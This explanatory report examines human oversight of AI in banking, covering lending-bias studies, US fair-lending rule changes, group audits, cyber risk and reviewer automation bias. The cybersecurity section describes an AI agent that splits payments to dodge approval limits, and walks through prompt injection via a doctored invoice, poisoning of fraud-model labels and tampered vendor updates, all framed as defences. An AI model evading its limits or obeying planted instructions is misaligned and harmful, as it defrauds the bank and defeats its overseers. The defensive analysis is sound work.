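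### Are machines fairer lenders than people?

Replacing people with software has sometimes reduced racial gaps in lending. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders in the United States made more than $800 billion in emergency loans to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government guaranteed every loan in full and set its size as a share of the firm's payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to worry about default, but they had far more applications than they could handle and could decide whom to serve first.

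Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, the most automated group, and 3.3% of those made by small banks, the least automated. Much of this difference came from the size and location of the businesses, because automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and didn't need a local branch.

Human discretion seems to explain part of the rest. An online marketplace sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random, without letting applicants choose. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan at fintech lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at conventional lenders. A group of small banks automated their processing during the program. Black-owned firms had received 4.4% of these banks' loans, and that share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The increase was larger in places with more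 anti-Black prejudice, measured by factors such as racist internet searches.

This evidence is historical and covers only software that took in applications and checked payrolls. The software did not predict who would repay, so the study cannot show that scoring models are fair. It does show that discretion can do harm when busy staff decide whose file to open first.

Models that do assess risk have a more mixed record. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid higher mortgage rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. The gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap elsewhere for loans bought by the government-sponsored mortgage companies and smaller for some government-insured mortgages, so automation had evidently not removed unequal pricing. In *Predictably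 Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared machine learning with older statistical models of mortgage default and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the better technology.

In 2018 and 2019, American lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, compares lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that did not know applicants' race. Observable risk factors, such as lower credit scores and higher debts, explained most of the difference. Risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. If so, even perfectly fair reviewers would have closed little of the overall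 gap by overriding biased decisions, because most of it reflected differences in applicants' finances that both reviewers and race-blind models would consider.

Language models can also react directly to an applicant's race if the file reveals it. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took real mortgage applications, changed only the stated race and credit score, and asked several companies' models for a decision. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current ones. The method is still useful because a lender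 can submit the same file twice, changing only the race, and compare the answers, which it cannot easily do with a loan officer who remembers the first version.

### American law now asks less about outcomes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in credit. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. Under that test, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a practice had a discriminatory effect and the lender couldn't justify it.

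The CFPB removed the disparate impact test in its April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. The bureau holds that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

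Opponents have filed two lawsuits. Fair housing and community groups filed the first in May 2026 with two firms, BLDS and SolasAI. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* notes that the rule affects consulting firms that lenders hire to check for violations, so those two firms also have a commercial interest. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

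A loan officer who refuses people because of their race breaks the law. But under its rule, the bureau for now reads ECOA as allowing a lender to use a model that refuses the same people because of their postcode, as long as no one intended that result. The lender may still be liable under other laws. The Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, as allowing disparate impact claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' complaint that ECOA and the Fair Housing Act now differ. State law can also go further than ECOA, as Earnest found.

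New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association argues that a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is large, while the lender must prove there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The safest course for lenders would then be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. This objection is serious if the association has described the rule correctly, because a small gap against census figures may have nothing to do with the lender.

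Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including lending, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The replacement drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps duties of transparency and documentation, and some consumer rights, when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

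These changes matter for human oversight because the effects test gave lenders a reason to compare outcomes by group. In the New Jersey suit, the mortgage bankers complain that every member lending in the state must now pay to check whether its underwriting and pricing produce uneven results. Lenders without such a duty may decide not to check.

### Auditing outcomes by group

People can oversee a model by studying its results in bulk. An auditor can group applicants from a year of decisions and compare the results, which can reveal differences between groups that a reviewer can't see in single files.

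Much of the advantage comes from sample size. In the example above, the model approved 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. With only 20 applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each group, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the gap would be nearly seven times that.

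As the mortgage evidence shows, a gap like this is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. An auditor could next compare approved borrowers from A and B who had the same score. If those from B repaid more often, the model has been overstating their risk. The auditor could also remove one input at a time and rerun the model. Suppose that leaving out a college's default rate changed the approvals to 590 in A and 520 in B, while expected defaults rose only from 5% to 5.1%. The approval ratio would then be 0.88, compared with the 0.79 that reviewers reached in the earlier example after reading 950 files, and the lender would have a fairer model with few extra defaults.

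The audit has to cover the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. If reviewers reverse 15% of refusals in group A and 6% in group B, a test of the model alone will show 0.75, while the final decisions give 0.73. Gaudeul and colleagues also want firms to examine overrides for bias and monitor the combined results of people and AI. A lender can tell each reviewer how their reversals differ between groups if it has a record of who overrode what, and why, which Earnest's underwriters allegedly did not keep.

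Audits are also difficult because an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Auditors can estimate it from names and addresses, as Howell and colleagues did for most of the business owners they studied, but they will misclassify some people. Auditors also can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender can partly fix this by approving a small random sample of applicants who narrowly miss its cut-off and tracking whether they repay, though it has to accept some extra losses.

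Auditors also have no single measure of fairness to apply. If one group has lower incomes on average, a model that predicts repayment equally well for both groups will usually approve fewer people from the poorer one. The people who set the lender's policy, such as the credit committee that chose the cut-offs, should decide how much of that difference is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. A statistical test can't settle this, and it shouldn't be left to someone reviewing case files.

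An audit doesn't help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt, so lenders still need to offer review on request. But an applicant who doesn't know that her college or postcode lowered her score is unlikely to ask for a review. If an auditor finds the proxy and the lender removes it, future decisions change for everyone it affected, including people who never complained.

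## Does human supervision reduce cybersecurity risk?

An auditor who compares results by group looks for unintended errors, whereas a cyberattacker causes errors on purpose, finds out which ones get past the checks, and tries again.

AI creates two kinds of cyber risk for a bank. Criminals can use AI to attack the bank, for example by searching its software for weaknesses or writing convincing emails to its staff. They can also attack the AI systems that the bank runs. Human reviewers do little to prevent the first kind of attack, since someone who checks loan decisions has no influence on whether the bank's web servers are up to date.

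The argument for human oversight therefore rests mainly on attacks on the bank's own AI. A credit model only produces a score, but an agent can have access to accounts, customer records and other software, and an attacker who manipulates the agent can use all of that access. If a person has to approve the agent's riskiest actions, the attacker also has to deceive that person to get those actions carried out.

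### An agent that reads an invoice

Suppose a bank receives an invoice for £18,400, due in 30 days, from the company that cleans its offices. An AI agent reads the invoice, finds the matching order, looks up the supplier's account number and proposes a payment. The bank sends the money only after an employee checks and approves the proposal.

The agent has to read documents from outside the bank, which gives outsiders a way to influence it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and doesn't always tell them apart. The invoice might state, somewhere people seldom look, that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent then proposes to pay the £18,400 to the attacker.

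Whether the employee notices a fraudulent payment depends largely on what the approval screen shows. If it shows only the supplier's name, the amount and a note that the invoice matches an order, the payment looks normal. If it also shows that the account number has changed since last month, the employee can phone the supplier to check. This warning should come from the payment system, not the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent's proposals may also control how it describes them.

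Rejecting a payment can't undo what the AI agent did before proposing it. If text planted by an attacker makes the agent email the bank's supplier list to a stranger, the reviewer has no payment to reject. The bank can prevent this by not letting the agent send email, and a log of every file the agent opened would at least help investigators afterwards.

Attackers can also try many times. If an employee catches nine out of ten doctored invoices, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has about an 88% chance of getting at least one paid. In practice, the first one caught should put the bank on alert, so employees need to report doctored invoices as well as reject them. The earlier test of whether a review pays for itself assumed that errors are accidental. An attacker raises the error rate and, by making false invoices look ordinary, lowers the share of errors that reviewers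 catch.

### Tampered data, excessive permissions and compromised suppliers

The bank might also use a model that gives each invoice a fraud score, and retrain it every month on invoices that staff have marked as legitimate or fraudulent. Someone who can change those marks can gradually train the model to treat a certain kind of fraudulent invoice as safe. The employee who approves payments then sees a low fraud score and has less reason to look closely. Even an employee who did look closely at a single case would see little sign of the problem.

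Human approval can even make this worse. If a few false invoices get past the employee, the bank may add them to its training data as examples of honest ones. Testing is a better defence. The bank can keep a fixed set of known frauds that nobody involved in training can alter, and test each new version of the model on it before use. If last month's version caught 46 of the 50 frauds and the new one catches 31, someone should find out why. The bank can also record who changed which labels in the training data.

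Excessive permissions make every other attack more harmful. Suppose the bank saves setup time by giving the agent the same access as a senior accountant. The agent can now pay up to £500,000, although the invoices it handles are rarely above £50,000. It can also create suppliers, change account numbers and read payroll files, none of which it needs to do. The employee sees each proposed payment but not these unused permissions, so only a review of the agent's access would reveal them.

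An agent with too much access can also cause losses without an attacker. The consultancy Deloitte gives the example of a payment-routing agent that gets around its limits and sends money to the wrong place. If payments above £50,000 also need a manager's approval, which takes days, the invoice agent might split a £60,000 bill into two payments of £30,000, which the employee would see but the manager would not. The bank can stop this if its payment system adds up everything owed to one supplier before applying the limit. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026), an opinion article, warns that the unexpected actions an agent takes to reach its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps working.

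A criminal can also reach the bank through a supplier. If someone takes over the cleaning company's email, their request to change the company's account number comes from its genuine address. A person is a good safeguard here, because an employee who knows the company might find the wording odd, and a call to the phone number already on file would settle the matter.

A compromised software supplier is much harder for an employee to detect. If an attacker alters an update to the agent, it may propose false payments and present them as routine. The employee may see a false account number on the screen if the same supplier provides the approval software. To catch this, the bank would have to test updates before installing them and compare each approved payment with the instruction its own payment system sends. This weakness affects many firms, since outside suppliers provided more than half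 of the highly material AI systems in the latest British survey.

### Which actions should a person approve?

If employees had to approve every step the agent took, they would spend most of their time on harmless ones. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has proposed judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes the proposal, which Chismon made for automated cyber defence. It also suits the invoice agent reasonably well:

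| Action | Can the bank undo it? | A sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and the matching order | No, but little can go wrong if the agent can read nothing else | Access to those records only, with a log |
| Draft a question to the supplier | Yes, until someone sends it | An address from the bank's own records |
| Pay £18,400 to an account the bank has paid before | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Approval by an employee |
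| Change the supplier's account number | Yes, but payments made in the meantime may be lost | No access for the agent, and a phone call by an employee |

Changing the account number in a supplier's record moves no money, so a bank that requires approval only for payments would miss it. Once the attacker's account is in the record, every later payment to that supplier looks normal to the person who approves it. If the bank doesn't let the AI agent change supplier records, a sentence planted in an invoice can't make the agent do so, and the payment system can reject any payment to an account that doesn't match the record.

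Human approval is still useful after the bank sets these limits, because an invoice can be false in ways that software can't check. For instance, the cleaning company might bill for a week when the offices were closed, and an employee who works there would know.

### What supervisors ask banks

The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) describes banks as taking a "measured approach" to generative AI and agents. Banks generally limit these systems to specific uses, with "human-in-the-loop accountability to manage risk", and so far use them mainly for productivity and customer service. The OCC says banks may consider expanding their use to material financial decisions. It lists cybersecurity threats, data poisoning, lack of explainability and difficulties with validation among the challenges these systems present.

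This describes what banks do and sets no requirement. In the same report, the OCC names multifactor authentication and timely software updates as defences against criminals who use AI against banks. It also says that AI can help banks monitor threats. It mentions human approval only for the banks' own AI.

By June 2026, supervisors were asking lenders more detailed questions about their controls. According to unnamed sources in The Daily Record (2026), supervisors asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits. They also asked about human oversight, "kill switches" for shutting systems down, and who had the authority to intervene. Risk from outside vendors was another major topic. A bank with the invoice agent could answer most of these questions only by showing how it had restricted the agent.

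Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

In October 2026, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, used AI agents in cyber defence, and used technology developed in China. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter. A summary by the Chinese news site CFi.CN, *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), adds that regulators asked how banks monitor and approve an AI system's actions, and whether they can audit its decisions afterwards. It says the regulators were mostly gathering information and had not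 issued binding new rules.

Anand and colleagues report that European supervisors, by contrast, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) feared serious disruption would come sooner than they had expected. Recovery plans apply after an attack has succeeded, whether or not the actions involved required human approval.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

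Much of the urgency dates from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company first gave the model only to selected companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

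On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's new AI model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders the same week. Bloomberg notes that none of Anthropic's published examples was specific to financial institutions. The closest was a browser weakness that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

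Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also saw major cybersecurity risks in Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)).

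On 15 May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA judged in a joint statement that the hacking skills of the most advanced AI models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to fix weaknesses faster, control access to their systems, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and prepare to recover from disruption. They also said boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set the firm's direction. The authorities presented the statement as reinforcing existing messages, not setting new expectations.

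The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). On 7 July the ECB (2026) wrote to bank chief executives that it expected "immediate and proactive measures". It gave them four months to draw up plans and told them to give priority to internet-facing and other exposed systems. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), limits on access to Mythos excluded euro-zone banks at the time. These banks therefore had to prepare for attacks that used a kind of tool they could not try on their own networks.

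The models have since improved. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. The models had no human help, and their cyber safeguards were disabled.

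Most of the steps the authorities recommend in response are ordinary security work. An employee who approves invoices can't stop a model from finding a flaw in the bank's email server. Approval could still limit the damage if an attacker got in through the server and tried to make the agent send a payment, unless the attacker also took over the employee's account and approved it.

### How many attacks have there been?

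There is very little public data on attacks against financial firms' own AI systems. In its spring report, the OCC calls fraud "a key driver of operational losses" but does not quantify AI's role. In a separate report on cybersecurity, the OCC (2026) notes an increase in threats from state-sponsored hackers and sophisticated criminal groups. Neither finding shows how often someone has deceived a bank's AI system or how often a reviewer has stopped an attempt.

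In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to hack banks in South Korea, as Anand and colleagues report. The attacker used AI as a tool, so the case isn't evidence about attacks on a bank's own agents.

In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain could see an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping software makers find and fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such weaknesses, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

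The low number of known attacks on banks' agents is weak evidence that the agents are safe. Few banks let agents initiate payments, so attackers have had few such agents to target. Firms also have reasons to keep quiet about breaches, and a bank might record a successful prompt injection as invoice fraud.

The evidence is better for limiting an agent's access than for supervising it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details (Martin). A bank can fix such weaknesses without having anyone watch the agent.

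### Employees can be deceived too

Attackers can deceive the people who must approve payments. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to criminals. The employee had received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and at first suspected fraud. The employee's doubts ended after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts before discovering the fraud.

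The criminals who defrauded Arup persuaded a person with the authority to pay, so they did not need to deceive or break into any AI system. A rule requiring human approval of payments would not have stopped the transfers, since a human did approve them. An agent that paid only accounts already in the company's records would have blocked the transfers, unless the criminals had also changed the records.

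The case is a good argument against relying on one person's judgment of whether a request seems genuine. Approval works better if the employee has to confirm unusual payments through a separate channel, such as a call to a number already on file. A second approver who checks independently also helps, but one who joins the same video call or just sees that a colleague has already agreed adds little protection.

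A payment system could also have interrupted the fraud at any of the 15 transfers, which averaged roughly $1.7 million each. For example, a bank could automatically hold large payments to new recipients for a day. The delay would apply no matter how convincing the video call was, and it would give the employee time to mention the secret transaction to someone else.

### When there is no time to ask

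Human approval can also be too slow. The cleaning company's invoice isn't due for 30 days, so the bank loses nothing if an employee takes an hour to check it. But an attacker already inside the bank's network may need only minutes to copy customer records. The UK authorities, including the FCA, therefore advise firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can operate about as fast as the attacks.

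Chismon, by contrast, wants a human to weigh each defensive action and answer for it (Martin). A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive action changes systems the bank is using. An automated defence that blocks the wrong connection can shut customers out of their accounts and cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Attackers can also clearly tell when an attempt works, while defenders often can't tell whether an action has succeeded. Chismon therefore considers AI agents not yet ready to be relied on for defence (Martin). The NCSC is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

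Each position is reasonable for some actions. If an employee's laptop suddenly starts copying thousands of customer files, software can disconnect it at once. A false alarm would interrupt one employee's work until someone reconnected the laptop. Disconnecting the bank's payment system would affect every customer, so a person should normally decide, even though the delay gives the attacker a few more minutes. The bank can agree in advance which actions the software may take alone and test them on a copy of the network. It can apply the same rule to the invoice agent by letting software suspend the agent when it tries to open a file it doesn't need.

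## How often do reviewers catch the system's errors?

Each of the five reasons for human oversight depends on a reviewer who notices errors and acts on them. In the earlier cost test, a lender needed its reviewers to catch about 39% of errors to break even. The share that reviewers actually catch varies with the task, the system and the working conditions, so there is no general figure.

### Four conditions

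To correct an error, a reviewer needs the information to see it, the time to look, the skill to judge it and the authority to disagree. Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant because of a debt owed by someone else with the same name. The reviewer has to see her credit record, not only her score, and needs a few minutes to compare addresses and dates of birth. The reviewer must also know that such mix-ups happen and be free to approve the loan without being punished if she later fails to repay.

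The reviewer can correct an error only if all four conditions hold. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the reviewer can correct about 66% of errors. If each holds in 80% of cases, the share falls to about 41%, barely enough for the lender to break even.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) disputes twelve common assumptions about oversight. Eight of them bear on the four conditions:

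| Condition | Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Automation does not influence human judgment | A recommendation frames the choice for the reviewer |
| Information | Explanations improve oversight | They can make a flawed output look sound |
| Information | The system hands unusual cases to a person | It may have no way to recognise them or pass them on |
| Time | Reviewers are able to do the task | They may be distracted or overloaded when an error appears |
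| Skill | Reviewers know what to do | Many have no clear instructions on when to intervene |
| Authority | Reviewers have the power to decide | They may fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right |
| Authority | Reviewers have the means to override | The software may make it slow or difficult |
| Authority | Reviewers have suitable intentions | Their employer may reward speed or profit instead |

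The other four assumptions concern the arrangement as a whole. People assume that the system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that people and machines together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The last assumption is probably the most tempting for a bank, which can add a reviewer faster than it can fix a model. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off proper testing because they expect reviewers to find the defects.

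Reviewers need more than formal authority to catch a system's errors. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands for repayment. Employees were supposed to check the demands, but many processed them without a proper review because management had set volume targets.

### Seventy-two seconds per decision

Suppose a bank gives a reviewer 400 decisions to check in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, or 63 if the reviewer spends an hour on lunch and meetings. At ten minutes per file, as in the earlier loan example, one person can read only 48 files in eight hours.

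A reviewer can spend more time on files that look doubtful. If a reviewer has 400 files to check in an eight-hour day and spends ten minutes on each of 20 doubtful ones, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each. This works well if the errors are in the doubtful files, but it makes errors in ordinary-looking files even harder to find.

Disagreeing with the system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. If a reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but must spend five minutes writing a reason for an override, each override takes as long as reviewing about four other files. This gives reviewers who have fallen behind an incentive to agree.

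Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and too little training. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

### Automation bias and wandering attention

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a wrong output despite evidence against it. Some of the clearest evidence of this automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can check answers against a known diagnosis. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

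A tool can cause automation bias and still improve decisions overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a test in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias, so the AI misled clinicians in fewer than 2% of cases and prevented many more errors than it caused. A bank's reviewers might similarly make better decisions with a good model than without one, yet catch few of the model's mistakes.

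Automation bias is not universal. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed their AI only weakly.

Reviewers' attention also tends to decline when errors are rare. If 2% of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong, the reviewer encounters one error an hour on average. If the model improves until only one in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer encounters one every 25 working days and may have stopped looking by then. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine's work.

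*Another potential AI problem*, an American Banker article (Crosman, 2026), reports that bank managers worry staff will miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. Reviewers may "tune out" if nothing they check is ever wrong. The article cites Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey in which 34% of 230 US banking professionals named automation bias as the top human risk. About 61% of the respondents were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. The survey recorded their concerns and did not measure how many errors reviewers miss, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks.

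Deloitte describes how an analyst can gradually start approving outputs faster and questioning them less. This change seldom shows up in a bank's model dashboards or its reports to regulators.

If reviewers become less attentive as models improve, review loses value because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate in the earlier cost test falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. Review then prevents an average loss of £3 per case instead of £60, but still costs £15 per case, excluding the cost of any wrong overrides.

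### Do people learn to ignore bad advice?

Johannes Walter, an economist at the research institute ZEW in Mannheim, wrote in The Parliament Magazine that people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

Biermann, Horton and Walter ran the experiment online with 1,565 people in the United States (*Advised by an Algorithm*, 2025). Participants saw 16 images, each with between 942 and 3,084 dots, and had 60 seconds to guess the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They earned more money for more accurate guesses.

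The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the result up to the whole image. In the main part of the experiment, it sampled only the edges of images that had most of their dots in the middle, so its estimates were much too low. The researchers compared three kinds of help with no help at all:

| Help given | Reliance on the algorithm | Accuracy of revised guesses |
|---|---|---|
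| Explanation of how the algorithm worked | Lower | No better, and possibly worse |
| Correct answer after each round | Lower | Better |
| Both | Lowest | No significant change |

Walter (2023) concludes in *Human Oversight Done Right* that spotting a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. Walter's summary is a little too pessimistic, because participants who received the explanation did move away from the bad advice, but they had no better number to replace it with.

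The biased algorithm still did better than unaided participants did on average in 14 of the 16 rounds. A reviewer can therefore be right that a model is biased and still make a decision worse by overriding it.

The evidence that explanations do harm has weakened. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the explanation lowered performance. The later version makes a weaker claim because most of the harm disappears when the researchers leave out implausibly low guesses.

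Another group of 302 participants saw images that alternated between the uneven pattern and an even one, for which the algorithm was accurate. They received both the explanation and the correct answers, and relied on the algorithm more when its advice was good. People can evidently learn when to trust a system if they can see where it works and fails.

In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions by text message with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that is no longer available. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never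 with the rest. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the model always argued against the student's answer. Students adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and still did so 61% of the time if it had been wrong four times in a row.

Other experiments in the series withheld the correct answers. Overall, participants who got feedback followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned which adviser to trust. The figures with feedback were lower than in the first experiment, probably because some of the later experiments ended with a question the participant had felt sure about.

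Checking a credit score is different from answering quiz questions, and a credit model isn't designed to persuade people. But Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with the model was much more persuasive than a plain statement of its answer. If a bank gives reviewers a chatbot to discuss cases with, they may be less likely to disagree with the system.

Reviewers often can't find out quickly whether a lending decision was right. An approved borrower may take a year to miss a payment, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show they would have repaid. But a fraud reviewer who questions a blocked card payment can phone the customer and often learn the same day whether it was genuine.

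### Overriding sound advice

Reviewers can also overrule a system when it is right. Walter cites research on American judges who used algorithms to assess the risk that defendants would reoffend. If the judges had followed the algorithms' recommendations, considerably fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety. But Walter also cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which workers overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes.

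When a system is usually right, wrongly overriding even a small share of its recommendations produces many errors. At the rates from the earlier cost test, a reviewer who sees 400 recommendations a day corrects about 5 of the 8 wrong ones but wrongly overrides about 12 of the 392 correct ones. About 70% of the reviewer's 17 overrides are therefore mistakes, even though overriding that often may look like good independent judgment.

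Seeing a system fail can make people too suspicious of it. Biermann and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. A reviewer who remembers one badly scored applicant may distrust the next hundred accurate scores.

### What gives a loan officer influence

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how these problems arise at German lenders, in consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers, from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders.

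The lenders' systems make recommendations as traffic-light colors. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, so the adviser asks a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently.

The yellow light helps reviewers spend their limited time on uncertain cases, and Züger and colleagues recommend using the same approach in other fields. It doesn't help when the system is confident and wrong. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded that he had no income and would have recommended a refusal. The adviser could see the mistake because they knew about the payment.

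Other interviewees said that online forms often have no space for such facts. Staff sometimes abandoned the automated process and handled an unusual case by hand, as one bank did for a home loan to parents on parental leave.

Züger and colleagues identify fourteen influences on the quality of these decisions, seven to do with staff and seven with technology. Several correspond to the four conditions:

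- Information depends on the quality of the data, the design of the screen and, for front-desk advisers, contact with the customer.
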